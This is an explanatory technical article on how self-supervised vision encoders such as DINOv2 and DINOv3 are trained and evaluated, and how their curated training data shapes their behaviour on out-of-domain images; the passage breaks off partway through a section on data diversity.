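# How self-supervised vision models such as DINOv2 handle images outside their training data

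## What is a self-supervised vision model, and what does "out of domain" mean for one?

A self-supervised vision model is a neural network that learns to describe images without human labels or captions. The network, called an *encoder*, turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its *features*. Among the best-known examples are Meta's DINOv2, released in 2023, and its successor DINOv3, released in 2025. Users download these encoders, leave them unchanged and train a small model on top, such as a classifier for bird species or a program that outlines tumours. Meta trained the encoders mostly on pictures from the web, but users often have very different pictures, and the features may not work as well on those.

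### From pixels to features

Both models are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network first cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap. An image of $H \times W$ pixels and patches of $P \times P$ pixels give $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224 × 224 photograph and DINOv2's patch size of 14 make 256 of them. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. One learned matrix $E$ maps those 588 values to a vector of $D$ numbers (384 in the smallest DINOv2, 1,536 in the largest). The network then puts one extra vector, the *class token*, at the front of the sequence and adds a learned code for position to every vector:

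$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The class token starts out identical for every picture. A stack of layers then updates all $N+1$ vectors. In each layer, self-attention adds a weighted mix of the other vectors to each vector, and a small network transforms each one separately. By the last layer, the class token contains information from the whole picture and serves as the image's feature. The other 256 vectors are the patch features. Self-attention also makes each patch feature depend on more than its own 14 × 14 pixels, so the same square of brown fur can have different features on a dog and on a rug.

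Later versions also have four *register tokens*, which contain no image content at the start. *DINO-QPM* (2026) notes that without them, large models tend to store information about the whole image in the vectors of patches that show little detail. The register tokens hold that information instead, and users discard them afterward.

### How DINOv2 learns without labels

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) combines three losses, all taken from earlier work. Its framework comes from the original DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues presented in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). This framework uses two copies of the network, a *student* and a *teacher*.

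Given a photograph of a dog in a park, the training program cuts two large and several small random crops from it and distorts them by shifting colours or adding blur. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives all of them. So the student may get an ear and some grass while the teacher gets most of the dog.

On top of each network's class token sits a small extra network, the head, which gives a score for each of about 128,000 *prototypes*. These are categories without names, and training itself shapes them. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher. The image-level loss is the cross-entropy between them, where $k$ runs over the prototypes:

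$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_k p_t^{(k)} \log p_s^{(k)}$$

The loss is low when the student's probabilities for one crop match the teacher's for a different crop of the same photograph. Only the student learns by gradient descent. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.994 to 1 over DINOv2's training. Caron and colleagues found that the teacher outperformed the student throughout training, which is why its outputs are a useful target.

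The two networks could agree simply by giving every image the same output. DINO prevents this collapse with two operations on the teacher's output. Centring subtracts a running mean from the scores so that no single prototype dominates for every image, but on its own it drives the output towards a uniform distribution. Sharpening, which uses a low softmax temperature, has the opposite effect. DINOv2 replaces centring with three rounds of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which evens out the use of prototypes across a batch. In Oquab and colleagues' step-by-step comparison, this replacement changed neither accuracy figure.

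The patch-level loss comes from Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*. Here the program hides some of the student's patches and shows the teacher the same crop uncovered. In iBOT the student gets the complete crop half the time, and otherwise loses between 10 and 50 percent of it. For each hidden patch $i$, the student's output has to match the teacher's probabilities at that position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{masked}} p_{ti} \log p_{si}$$

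The target is the teacher's description of the patch, and the student never has to reconstruct pixels.

The third term, KoLeo, spreads features apart. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues devised it in *Spreading vectors for similarity search* (2018), from a statistical estimator of entropy. DINOv2 scales the class-token features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a batch to unit length, finds each one's distance to its nearest neighbour, and computes

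$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Big(\min_{j \neq i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert\Big)$$

Because of the logarithm, moving a neighbour from distance 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss exactly as much as moving it from 0.5 to 1. The loss therefore pushes near-duplicates apart strongly but barely affects distant points. KoLeo has a weight of 0.1 in the total loss.

The loss terms help with different tasks. When Oquab and colleagues removed KoLeo, retrieval of matching photographs of Oxford landmarks fell from 63.9 to 55.6 (mean average precision, out of 100), while ImageNet classification accuracy fell by half a point. When they removed the masked-patch loss, retrieval barely changed, but segmentation (labelling every pixel) fell from 47.1 to 44.2 on a standard overlap measure.

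None of the three loss terms uses object categories, so what the features separate depends on the training images and the distortions. The image-level loss pulls together the features of crops that differ in colour and blur, so the features tend to lose those differences. That is fine for holiday pictures but may be less suitable for medical images where the diagnosis depends on an exact shade. The loss terms also don't constrain which features the model gives to kinds of images absent from training.

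### Using the features frozen

After pretraining, the heads are discarded and only the encoder is kept. Most users then freeze the encoder, so its weights no longer change and it always produces the same description of a given image.

The simplest way to classify images with the model's features needs no further training. The features of some labelled images are stored, and a new image is classified by a vote among the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space. Caron and colleagues found that 20 neighbours worked best in most of their runs. A *linear probe* instead uses a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ to turn the feature vector $f$ into class scores $Wf + b$, and only $W$ and $b$ are trained on the labels. This classifier can compute very little by itself, so if it succeeds, the distinction was already in the features in an easily readable form. Failure is weaker evidence, because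 the information may be present in a form that no flat boundary picks out. Oquab and colleagues tried 52 settings of the probe, varying the learning rate and the choice of layers and tokens, and reported the best result on the validation set. This is common practice, but it slightly inflates the reported result.

Tasks that need an answer at every location, such as depth estimation, use the patch features. The decoder that reads these features can be one linear layer or a much larger network, such as DPT for depth maps or Mask2Former for segmentation. The more the decoder learns, the weaker a good score is as evidence that the features are good. In Oquab and colleagues' Mask2Former experiment, the frozen encoder accounted for only 66% of the weights.

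People leave the encoder frozen largely because one pass through it can serve several tasks and a probe has few weights to fit. On ordinary photographs, retraining the encoder improves accuracy only slightly. It raised the largest DINOv2 model from 86.5% to 88.5% on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. DINOv3 is the only learned part of *Back to the Feature* (2026), a system that works out the position and orientation of objects.

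The family itself is short. DINO learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million training images with the labels left out, using networks of up to 85 million weights. DINOv2 brought 1.1 billion weights and 142 million images, most of which its makers pulled from the web for their likeness to curated collections. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, went to 6.7 billion weights and a main collection of 1.7 billion Instagram images. At that scale a fault became serious. Classification kept improving as training went on, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps, because patch features grew similar to patches that had nothing to do with them. Their remedy, *Gram anchoring*, compares the student with an earlier snapshot of the teacher. If the rows of $X_S$ and $X_G$ are the unit-length patch features of the student and the snapshot, the extra loss is

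$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

It penalises changes in the pattern of similarities between patches but lets the features themselves change. DINOv3 still appears to be the newest DINO model, since it is the latest one in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, a November 2026 comparison of 24 self-supervised models.

### Outside of which distribution?

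Frozen features are used with two separate rounds of training. Meta trained the encoder on one set of images, and the kinds of images in that set, together with their proportions, are the *pretraining distribution*. The user trained the probe on another set, the *task distribution*. A new image can resemble one distribution and not the other. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as out of distribution with respect to a particular *stage* of training if it is unlikely under that stage's data. An image can be in or out of distribution for each of the two stages, which gives four cases.

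| | Inside the task distribution | Outside the task distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the pretraining distribution** | A photograph of a beagle, given to a probe trained on photographs of dog breeds | A photograph of a frog, given to a probe trained on cats and dogs |
| **Outside the pretraining distribution** | A chest X-ray, given to a probe trained on chest X-rays | A slice from a CT scan, given by mistake to the chest X-ray probe |

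The beagle is the easy case because "dog" is one of the probe's two outputs. The encoder may produce excellent features for the frog, since frog photos are common on the web, but the probe's two probabilities must still sum to one. Even with a better encoder, the probe will return "cat" or "dog", perhaps with high confidence.

With the chest X-ray, the problem is the encoder. The correct answer is one of the probe's outputs, and the probe was trained on images like this one, but it can use only the distinctions made by an encoder trained on web photographs. If two lungs that differ only by a faint shadow get the same features, the probe can't tell them apart, however many labels it is trained on. The CT slice has both problems. The frog requires another label or a refusal to answer, whereas a failure on X-rays may require another encoder.

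Neither boundary is sharp, and the pretraining boundary is harder to place because, as Wang and colleagues stress, outsiders can often observe only part of the pretraining data. A large web crawl probably contains some X-rays. *Contextures* (2025) argues that pretraining sets are now so big that a test image of a truly absent kind is very unlikely, so the only remaining difference is how common each kind of image is. That seems right for everyday photographs. It is less convincing for a rare tissue stain, and a handful of examples among a hundred million may teach an encoder very little anyway. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can also look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. Even when a domain is new to the probe, the encoder may have seen it during pretraining.

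### New look or new content

An image can also depart from a distribution in appearance or in content. A change of *appearance* gives a known class a new look, like a cat drawn in charcoal. A change of *content* brings in a new class, like the frog. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls these covariate shift and novelty. The distinction matters because the classifier may well be right about a known class with a new look, but it has no correct label for a new class.

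Their example uses a conventional network and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The network is 93.7% accurate on the original images, but its accuracy falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. There is no natural point along this scale at which the images leave the distribution. Extreme changes in appearance also gradually become changes in content, because a picture so washed out that no dog is visible arguably should no longer be labelled "dog".

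Self-supervised pretraining uses no classes, so the term "new class" only makes sense relative to the probe. For the pretraining data, we can say only that a kind of object or visual appearance was rare or absent.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as handled badly

A detector of outside images gives each image an *OOD score* (for out-of-distribution), which should be higher the less the image resembles some reference distribution. Researchers usually grade the score $s$ in two ways. *AUROC* is the chance that a random outside image scores higher than a random inside one,

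$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\big),$$

so that 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. *FPR95* fixes a threshold that accepts 95% of inside images and reports the share of outside images that slip through as well. Lower is better. The two can disagree badly. Suppose every outside image scores higher than 92% of the inside ones and lower than the rest. AUROC is then 92%, which looks respectable, and FPR95 is 100%: the detector stops nothing.

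Both numbers measure unfamiliarity, but a user needs to know about *competence*, which is whether the features support a given task on given inputs well enough for the task's purpose. The same features might easily separate frontal from side-on chest X-rays but fail to separate a small tumour from the shadow of a rib.

Guérin and colleagues define the *scope* of a model $f$ as the set of inputs where its answer equals the true one, $D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$, and compare it with the set of inputs inside the training distribution. As the brightness example shows, some inputs outside the training distribution are in scope, and some inside it are not. A detector that rejected every image at factor 2 and accepted every original would have an AUROC of 100%. But it would also discard the 80.4% of brightened images that the network classifies correctly and accept the 6.3% of originals that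 the network gets wrong.

DINOv3 was trained on images from Instagram, which presumably include few of cataract surgery. Yet *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) found that a model that labelled the phases of an operation from the frozen features of the larger DINOv3 encoders beat one built on I3D, a supervised video network, in all five splits of the data.

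The usual tests of detectors do not separate unfamiliar images from ones the classifier gets wrong. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) points out that these tests count every validation image of a known class as "inside", even if the classifier mislabels it, and so penalize detectors for flagging images that should be flagged. When the misclassified images were removed, a very simple detector that uses the classifier's highest probability performed about as well as newer methods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that, on CIFAR-10, every detector tested separated outside images much better from correctly classified inside images than from misclassified ones. These scores therefore partly measure how hard an image is to classify. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer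 the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that larger models and more data do not fix this, because the methods measure a classifier's uncertainty or a distance between features, and an image well within the training distribution can score high on either.

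## What was in the training data of DINOv2 and DINOv3?

Nobody outside Meta can inspect the full set of images used to train DINOv2 or DINOv3, but Meta has described how it built both datasets. For DINOv2, it also published the number of images from every source, which is enough to roughly estimate the pretraining distribution. Less information is available for DINOv3.

### From a web crawl to 744 million images

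DINOv2's training set, LVD-142M, has 142 million images, about 125 million of which came from a crawl of the web. Oquab and colleagues collected the address of every image embedded in the pages of a public crawl repository, which they do not name. They discarded addresses that were unsafe or on restricted domains and downloaded the rest. Then they removed copies, filtered out unsafe content such as pornography, and blurred identifiable faces. This left 1.2 billion images according to the main text of their paper and 1.3 billion according to its appendix. Because of the blurring, the crawl probably supplied few sharp faces.

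The web is also full of near-copies, such as one product photo at three sizes. To find them, Oquab and colleagues ran every image through a network built for copy detection and compared the resulting vectors by *cosine similarity*:

$$m(s,r) = \frac{f(s) \cdot f(r)}{\lVert f(s) \rVert \, \lVert f(r) \rVert}$$

Here $f(s)$ and $f(r)$ are the vectors of two images. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each image, the program found the 64 most similar images and linked it to those with a similarity above 0.6. It then kept one image from each linked group, which left 1.1 billion images.

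Near-copies of test images also had to be removed, because an encoder trained on them would score too well. Oquab and colleagues therefore compared the crawl with the training and test images of the benchmarks they planned to use. They lowered the similarity threshold to 0.45 to catch looser resemblances and discarded every group that contained a match. This removed about a third of the pool, leaving 744 million images. It did not remove new photographs of the same subjects, which they searched for in the next step.

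### Retrieval from seed datasets

Oquab and colleagues discarded most of the 744 million images before training, keeping those that resembled images in a *seed dataset*, a curated collection used as a query. The largest seed dataset is ImageNet-22k, which has 14.2 million images in about 22,000 categories. The original DINO was trained on its subset ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories.

For seed datasets with more than a million images, DINOv2 used *sample-based* retrieval, which takes each seed image's nearest neighbours from the pool. It retrieved four neighbours per image for ImageNet-22k and for Google Landmarks, a collection of photographs of famous places. For ImageNet-1k it retrieved 32, to make those images a core part of the dataset.

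For smaller seed datasets, the DINOv2 team retrieved images by cluster. They first sorted the crawled images into 100,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by their nearest centre. They then took 10,000 crawled images from each cluster that contained more than three of a seed dataset's images, up to a million images per seed dataset.

Dividing the totals before the cap by 10,000 gives the number of matching clusters. A seed of bird photographs matched 130 clusters, while a seed of artworks from the Metropolitan Museum matched 6,286. The cap reduced both to a million images, discarding about a quarter of the bird candidates and 98% of the museum ones. LVD-142M therefore samples images like the museum's much more sparsely than images like the bird photographs.

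### What LVD-142M consists of

| Source | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k itself | 14,197,086 | 10.0% |
| Crawled images nearest to ImageNet-22k | 56,788,344 | 40.0% |
| Crawled images nearest to ImageNet-1k | 40,997,344 | 28.8% |
| Google Landmarks and its nearest crawled images | 7,902,350 | 5.6% |
| Mapillary, a collection of street scenes | 1,434,262 | 1.0% |
| Crawled images from clusters matching the other seeds | 20,790,000 | 14.6% |
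| **Total** | **142,109,386** | **100%** |

ImageNet and the images retrieved for their similarity to it make up 111,982,774 of the 142,109,386 images in LVD-142M, or 78.8%. Together they number about eight times as many images as ImageNet alone. Describing LVD-142M as "images from the web" is therefore misleading.

The dataset probably contains somewhat fewer than 142 million different images. The totals for retrieval by sample are exact multiples of the sizes of the seed datasets (14,197,086 × 4 = 56,788,344), which suggests that an image retrieved twice is counted twice. ImageNet-22k contains ImageNet-1k, so the four nearest neighbours retrieved for an ImageNet-1k photograph as part of ImageNet-22k are also among the 32 retrieved for it as part of ImageNet-1k. That overlap alone would account for about five million repeats, all of them close to ImageNet-1k.

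The other seeds, which supplied the last 14.6%, are mostly benchmarks for computer vision:

- **Animals, plants and food:** CUB-200-2011 (birds), Oxford-IIIT Pet (cats and dogs), Flowers-102, Food-101
- **Vehicles and objects:** Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft, Caltech 101, Pascal VOC 2007 and 2012
- **Scenes and rooms:** SUN397, ADE20K, NYU Depth V2, SUN RGB-D
- **Streets and buildings:** Cityscapes, KITTI, AmsterTime (old and new views of Amsterdam), and landmark photographs from Oxford and Paris
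- **Surfaces and art:** DTD (textures), Met (museum artworks)

This list may be incomplete, because Oquab and colleagues mark the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as retrieval queries elsewhere in their paper but omit them from their table of counts.

No seed is devoted to medical scans, microscope slides, satellite images or documents, but some pictures in the roughly 22,000 categories of ImageNet-22k, or their neighbours, may well show an X-ray or a blood cell. Oquab and colleagues also describe no minimum similarity for retrieval by sample. Each ImageNet-22k picture brought in four neighbours however distant they were, so a picture without good matches in the pool brought in less similar images. Even one ten-thousandth of this dataset would be about 14,000 images. Nobody went looking for images from these fields, so their share probably depends on chance and loose resemblance.

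Most of the benchmarks in DINOv2's original evaluation also served as seeds, so their images lie well inside the pretraining distribution even though near-copies were removed. Oquab and colleagues kept some datasets aside, including iNaturalist, to test the encoder on other domains. iNaturalist contains photographs of birds, insects and plants, but the bird and flower seeds had already brought in two million images between them, not counting any from ImageNet, so its subjects were not very new to the encoder.

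### How ImageNet also judged the similarity

The retrieval step for LVD-142M compared images by the cosine similarity of their features. These features came from another vision transformer, which had been trained without labels on ImageNet-22k. ImageNet therefore influenced LVD-142M twice, as the main set of query images and as the training data of the network that compared the images.

Suppose this network separates terriers from spaniels well but gives all X-rays nearly the same features. A terrier in the seed data would then retrieve more terriers, while an X-ray might retrieve any X-ray, or any grey picture with a bright shape in the middle. Dogs would also be spread over many clusters and X-rays packed into a few, so a selection made with these clusters would distinguish between kinds of dog more finely than between kinds of X-ray. The network had no labels, so categories influenced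 the selection only indirectly, through ImageNet, whose pictures people had chosen to illustrate categories.

Oquab and colleagues did not test how much the choice of network used to select images mattered. The best evidence comes from *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Vo, Khalidov and colleagues, 2024), which used a related method to curate the same web pool with features from three different networks. The quality of the result depended strongly on the network. Features from a network trained on the raw pool worked much worse than those from networks trained on ImageNet, so broader training data alone does not make a network a good replacement for one trained on ImageNet. The experiment does not show which kinds of images each network left out.

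### DINOv3: 17 billion Instagram images

Vo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DINOv2, objected to retrieval on more basic grounds, arguing that selecting images by their similarity to particular datasets may ignore much of what the web contains. Siméoni and colleagues partly followed their advice for DINOv3. They started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's content moderation, and used them in two ways.

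Most of the known training images were chosen by clustering. Siméoni and colleagues computed DINOv2 features for the pool and sorted the images into 200 million clusters. They grouped these into 8 million clusters, then 800,000, 100,000 and 25,000. Balanced sampling from this hierarchy gave 1,689 million images, which they named LVD-1689M.

DINOv3's training data also included images retrieved from the same pool using seed datasets, much as in DINOv2. The paper does not name the seed datasets or give the number of images retrieved. The full mixture combined the clustered and retrieved images with public datasets, including ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-22k and Mapillary. The paper uses the name LVD-1689M for the clustered part alone when describing the data, but for the whole mixture in a table of results.

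The size of each part doesn't show how often its images were used in training. In 10% of batches, every image came from ImageNet-1k, and the other batches mixed all the other sources. With 4,096 images per batch and a million steps in the main phase, about 410 million draws came from ImageNet-1k, or roughly 320 for each of its photographs. The other sources together had about 3.7 billion draws. Even if all of these had come from LVD-1689M, each Instagram image would have been drawn only about twice.

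The same calculation for the largest DINOv2 model gives about 14 draws per image. DINOv3's pretraining therefore repeats ImageNet-1k much more often than DINOv2's, even though its data distribution is far broader.

### How balanced sampling works

In any large pool of images, a few subjects dominate. Balanced sampling puts a cap on each cluster. If $|C_j|$ is the size of cluster $j$ and $N$ is the desired number of images, one looks for the cap $n$ that satisfies, as nearly as possible,

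$$\sum_j \min(n, |C_j|) = N$$

A cluster larger than $n$ contributes $n$ randomly chosen images, and a smaller one contributes all it has. Take an invented pool of 1,000 images from which we want 300. The right cap is 100:

| Cluster | In the pool | Kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 700 | 100 | 70% | 33% |
| Dogs | 200 | 100 | 20% | 33% |
| Bedrooms | 90 | 90 | 9% | 30% |
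| Plungers | 10 | 10 | 1% | 3% |

With a hierarchy, the same rule applies again inside each cluster. If the 200 dogs are 180 Labradors and 20 greyhounds, a cap of 80 per breed keeps 80 Labradors and all 20 greyhounds. Greyhounds rise from a tenth of the dogs to a fifth.

The method needs a hierarchy because ordinary k-means does not give each subject one cluster. It minimises the total distance between images and their cluster centres, and splitting a large group usually reduces that total more than giving a rare subject its own centre. In Vo and colleagues' web pool, 300 of 10,000 clusters showed websites, so capping the number of images taken from each cluster would still let in up to 300 times that number of website images.

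If $p$ is the density of images in a feature space of $d$ dimensions, the density of the cluster centres is approximately proportional to $p^{d/(d+2)}$. For 1,024 dimensions the exponent is 0.998, so the centres are distributed almost exactly as the images are. Clustering the centres again, for $T$ rounds in total, changes the exponent to $(d/(d+2))^T$. As $T$ grows, the exponent approaches zero and the centres spread more evenly over the occupied space. Each round makes them only slightly more even, so Vo and colleagues also repeat the clustering within a level, using only a few points near each centre.

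Balancing can also remove useful images. Nine of the 50 largest clusters in the original pool showed bedrooms, other interiors or buildings, and together they held over 35 million images, or 5% of the pool. Balancing kept about 600,000 of these, which made up 0.6% of the curated set. Someone who wants a model to label the furniture in a room might reasonably prefer the unbalanced pool.

### Does it cover "all visual concepts"?

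Sampling can only rebalance the images already in the pool. In the example above, there are still only ten plungers after sampling, and a subject with no images in the pool still has none. Siméoni and colleagues write that their curation "guarantees a balanced coverage of all visual concepts appearing on the web", but it cannot guarantee this because their pool contained only public posts on one platform.

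DINOv3's image pool comes from Instagram, where people post screenshots, diagrams and probably their own X-rays as well as ordinary photos. But people post what they want others to see, and moderation removes some images, perhaps including graphic pictures of wounds or surgery. Scanned forms, routine tissue slides and raw factory inspection images are presumably rare there. DINOv2's crawl was smaller but took pictures from many kinds of web pages, so DINOv3's pool may be narrower in some respects. Meta trained a separate encoder for satellite images on a dedicated dataset, SAT-493M.

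Even within Instagram, "balanced" is probably too strong a word. Dividing 1,689 million images equally among 25,000 top-level clusters would require about 67,600 from each, and any cluster with fewer images could not fill its share. Chen (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, applied the method to microscope images of tissue and found that the smallest top-level clusters ran out. Every curated subset with more than 1% of the data had a significant imbalance, and Siméoni and colleagues kept about 10% of their pool. Instagram's clusters may be less uneven than those of tissue images, but we cannot tell without knowing their sizes.

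Vo and colleagues define a concept as whatever a group of similar images has in common. In practice, similarity is measured using a model's features. For DINOv3, those features came from DINOv2, which had been trained on a dataset that was 79% ImageNet and images similar to it. If DINOv2 gives two tissue stains similar features, the clustering treats them as one concept and doesn't balance them against each other. ImageNet may therefore have influenced even the selection of Instagram images, in addition to its direct use in batches that contained only ImageNet.

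### What outsiders can check

For DINOv2, Meta released the models and the training code but not the dataset, LVD-142M. *Franca* (Venkataramanan, Pariza et al., 2025) compares the openness of nine vision models and lists DINOv2's training data as neither public nor downloadable. Outsiders can still examine ImageNet-22k, Google Landmarks and Mapillary, which were included in full and together make up 12% of the dataset. The seed images used to retrieve the rest are also known, so one can guess at what it contains, but no list shows which crawled images were retrieved.

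Secondhand accounts of the training data can easily be wrong. Venkataramanan and colleagues write that LVD-142M includes Pascal VOC and ADE20K, but Oquab and colleagues list both only as queries, used to retrieve similar images. This matters when either dataset is later used as a test, because the encoder trained on images that resemble the dataset rather than on the dataset itself.

DINOv3's training data is harder to audit than DINOv2's. Siméoni and colleagues share the models and code, and Vo and colleagues have published the code for the clustering method, so anyone can apply it to another pool. However, outsiders cannot get the Instagram pool. The retrieval seeds are also unnamed, so the calculations that work for DINOv2 cannot be repeated for DINOv3. DINOv2's data preparation included a search for near-copies of test images, but the account of DINOv3's does not mention one. A hospital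 that posted example scans on Instagram years ago cannot find out whether they were in the training set.

Tests of the finished encoder give indirect evidence about its training data. Oquab and colleagues tested DINOv2 on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from 54 countries. It scored 89.7% for Europe and 74.0% for Africa, and 90.5% for high-income homes and 67.4% for low-income ones. They conclude that the model is biased towards wealthy Western households. A shortage of training pictures from poorer homes is a likely cause, but the scores can't confirm it, because some objects may be harder to recognise in some homes and the classifier on top of the encoder had its own training data.

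When an encoder is trained on open data, people can inspect that data directly. Franca follows DINOv2's general design with several changes. Its two larger versions were trained on 599 million images from LAION-COCO, a public web collection, and its smallest on the 13 million images of ImageNet-21K. The largest Franca matches the largest DINOv2 on ImageNet, at 86.0% in Venkataramanan and colleagues' test. LAION's images come with text that was not used in training, but an auditor could search it for chest X-rays, count them, and check whether any come from the test set. Users still need to check how open the data is for each model, because Web-SSL, another encoder in the comparison, was trained on a two-billion-image dataset that Venkataramanan and colleagues list as public but not downloadable.

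## How much does the training data decide what the features can do?

The most direct way to measure the effect of training data is to train the same network several times and change only the images. Meta did this for both DINOv2 and DINOv3. The choice of images made a large difference on some tests and almost none on others, and no way of selecting them was best on every test.

### One network, four collections

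Oquab and colleagues trained their largest architecture separately on four datasets: ImageNet-22k, ImageNet-22k without the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k, LVD-142M, and 142 million images drawn at random from the same web source as LVD-142M. Every run had the same number of steps, fewer than the released model. The scores below are linear-probe accuracies, except for ADE20k (overlap with the correct segmentation) and Oxford (mean average precision in retrieval).

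| Test | ImageNet-22k | Without ImageNet-1k classes | Random web images | LVD-142M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 85.9 | 85.3 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet-A, hard photographs | 73.5 | 70.3 | 59.4 | 73.9 |
| iNaturalist 2018, species | 81.1 | 80.1 | 68.0 | 82.3 |
| iNaturalist 2021, species | 85.6 | 85.1 | 76.4 | 86.4 |
| Oxford landmarks | 62.5 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 64.6 |
| Places205, scenes | 67.0 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
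| ADE20k, scene segmentation | 46.6 | 46.2 | 48.5 | 47.7 |

Training on random web images instead of LVD-142M lowered accuracy on ImageNet-1k by 2.5 points. It lowered accuracy by 14.5 points on ImageNet-A, which collects photographs of ImageNet categories that an earlier network got wrong, and by 14.3 points on iNaturalist 2018. Someone who looked only at the ImageNet-1k score would therefore underestimate how much the choice of training data matters on the other two benchmarks.

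But the random images gave the best result on ADE20k and narrowly beat ImageNet-22k on Places205. Both tests consist of rooms, streets and landscapes. The raw crawl may simply contain more rooms, although nobody tested this explanation. Vo and colleagues found that a few huge clusters of interiors and buildings made up 5% of the web pool, so a random sample of 142 million would include about seven million such pictures. ADE20k was one of the seeds for LVD-142M, but each of the smaller seeds could add at most a million images.

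Removing the ImageNet-1k categories from ImageNet-22k took away about 1.3 million of its 14.2 million pictures, but accuracy on those categories fell by only 0.6 points. The encoder could still tell the 1,000 missing kinds of object apart, presumably because ImageNet-22k has many close relatives, such as other dogs and other tools. The loss was larger on ImageNet-A (3.2 points) and on Oxford landmarks (3.8 points). So a category can be absent from the pretraining data without much harm if similar ones are present, at least for easy photographs.

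LVD-142M has ten times as many images as ImageNet-22k, but its advantage was at most 2.1 points. Oquab and colleagues conclude that the more diverse collection improves features in domains that ImageNet-22k does not cover. The direction of the results supports this conclusion, but the table doesn't show how much scores vary across repeated runs, and a gain of 0.6 on Places205 could easily be noise. A big improvement was perhaps unlikely because nearly four-fifths of LVD-142M is ImageNet and images similar to it.

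### Clustering, retrieval and raw Instagram

Siméoni and colleagues ran a similar comparison for DINOv3, with 200,000 training steps instead of a million. One of their tests, ObjectNet, contains photos of household objects in unusual positions and places.

| Test | Raw pool | Clustering | Retrieval | Full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, nearest neighbours | 80.1 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
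| ImageNet-1k, linear probe | 84.8 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| ObjectNet | 70.3 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
| iNaturalist 2021, species | 70.1 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Paris landmarks | 63.3 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 85.9 |

Balancing the pool by clustering raised the landmark score by almost 22 points and the species score by 11, but it slightly lowered the nearest-neighbour score on ImageNet. Retrieval did better than clustering on ImageNet and species but worse on ObjectNet and landmarks. This is roughly what one would expect, since only retrieval favours the subjects of the seed datasets.

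The mixture scored highest on all five tests. Part of its lead on ImageNet may come from its copy of ImageNet-1k. The retrieval seeds are unnamed, so outsiders can't tell whether the species result reflects general quality or a seed dataset with many images of plants and animals. The table also has no segmentation test, the kind of test on which raw data had done better for DINOv2.

### More variety or a closer match?

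In both comparisons the collections differed in size, variety and subject matter all at once. Hammoud, Das and colleagues (2024), in *On Pretraining Data Diversity for Self-Supervised Learning*, tried to separate these by fixing the amount of computation. Their budget $\mathcal{C}$ is the total number of images that the network processes, counting repeats. With $N$ distinct images and $\mathcal{E}$ passes through them,

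$$\mathcal{C} = N \cdot \mathcal{E}, \qquad \mathcal{D} = \frac{N}{\mathcal{C}} = \frac{1}{\mathcal{E}}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is their measure of diversity. It counts only distinct images, so a million different photographs of one street would score as highly as a million photographs of everything.

When the pretraining and test images came from the same distribution, using a larger number of distinct images always helped. On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, going from 5,000 images to 50,000 with the same amount of training raised the original DINO method's accuracy from 15.7% to 40.9%. Another experiment started with 65,000 images from 100 ImageNet categories and added 65,000 more. Adding images from the same 100 categories improved the features, whether the images came from ImageNet or from web searches. Adding images from other categories made the features slightly worse than adding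 none, by about one point for SimCLR, a method that learns to match two crops of the same picture.

The largest experiment compared ImageNet-1k with YFCC100M, a collection of photographs from Flickr. The budget was 98 million images, which allows one pass through YFCC100M or about 77 through ImageNet. To measure how far each collection was from each task, Hammoud and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It summarises each set of images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its features in an older network called Inception:

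$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower value means the network's features for the two sets are more similar. The accuracies here are for a vision transformer trained with MoCo v3, a method related to SimCLR.

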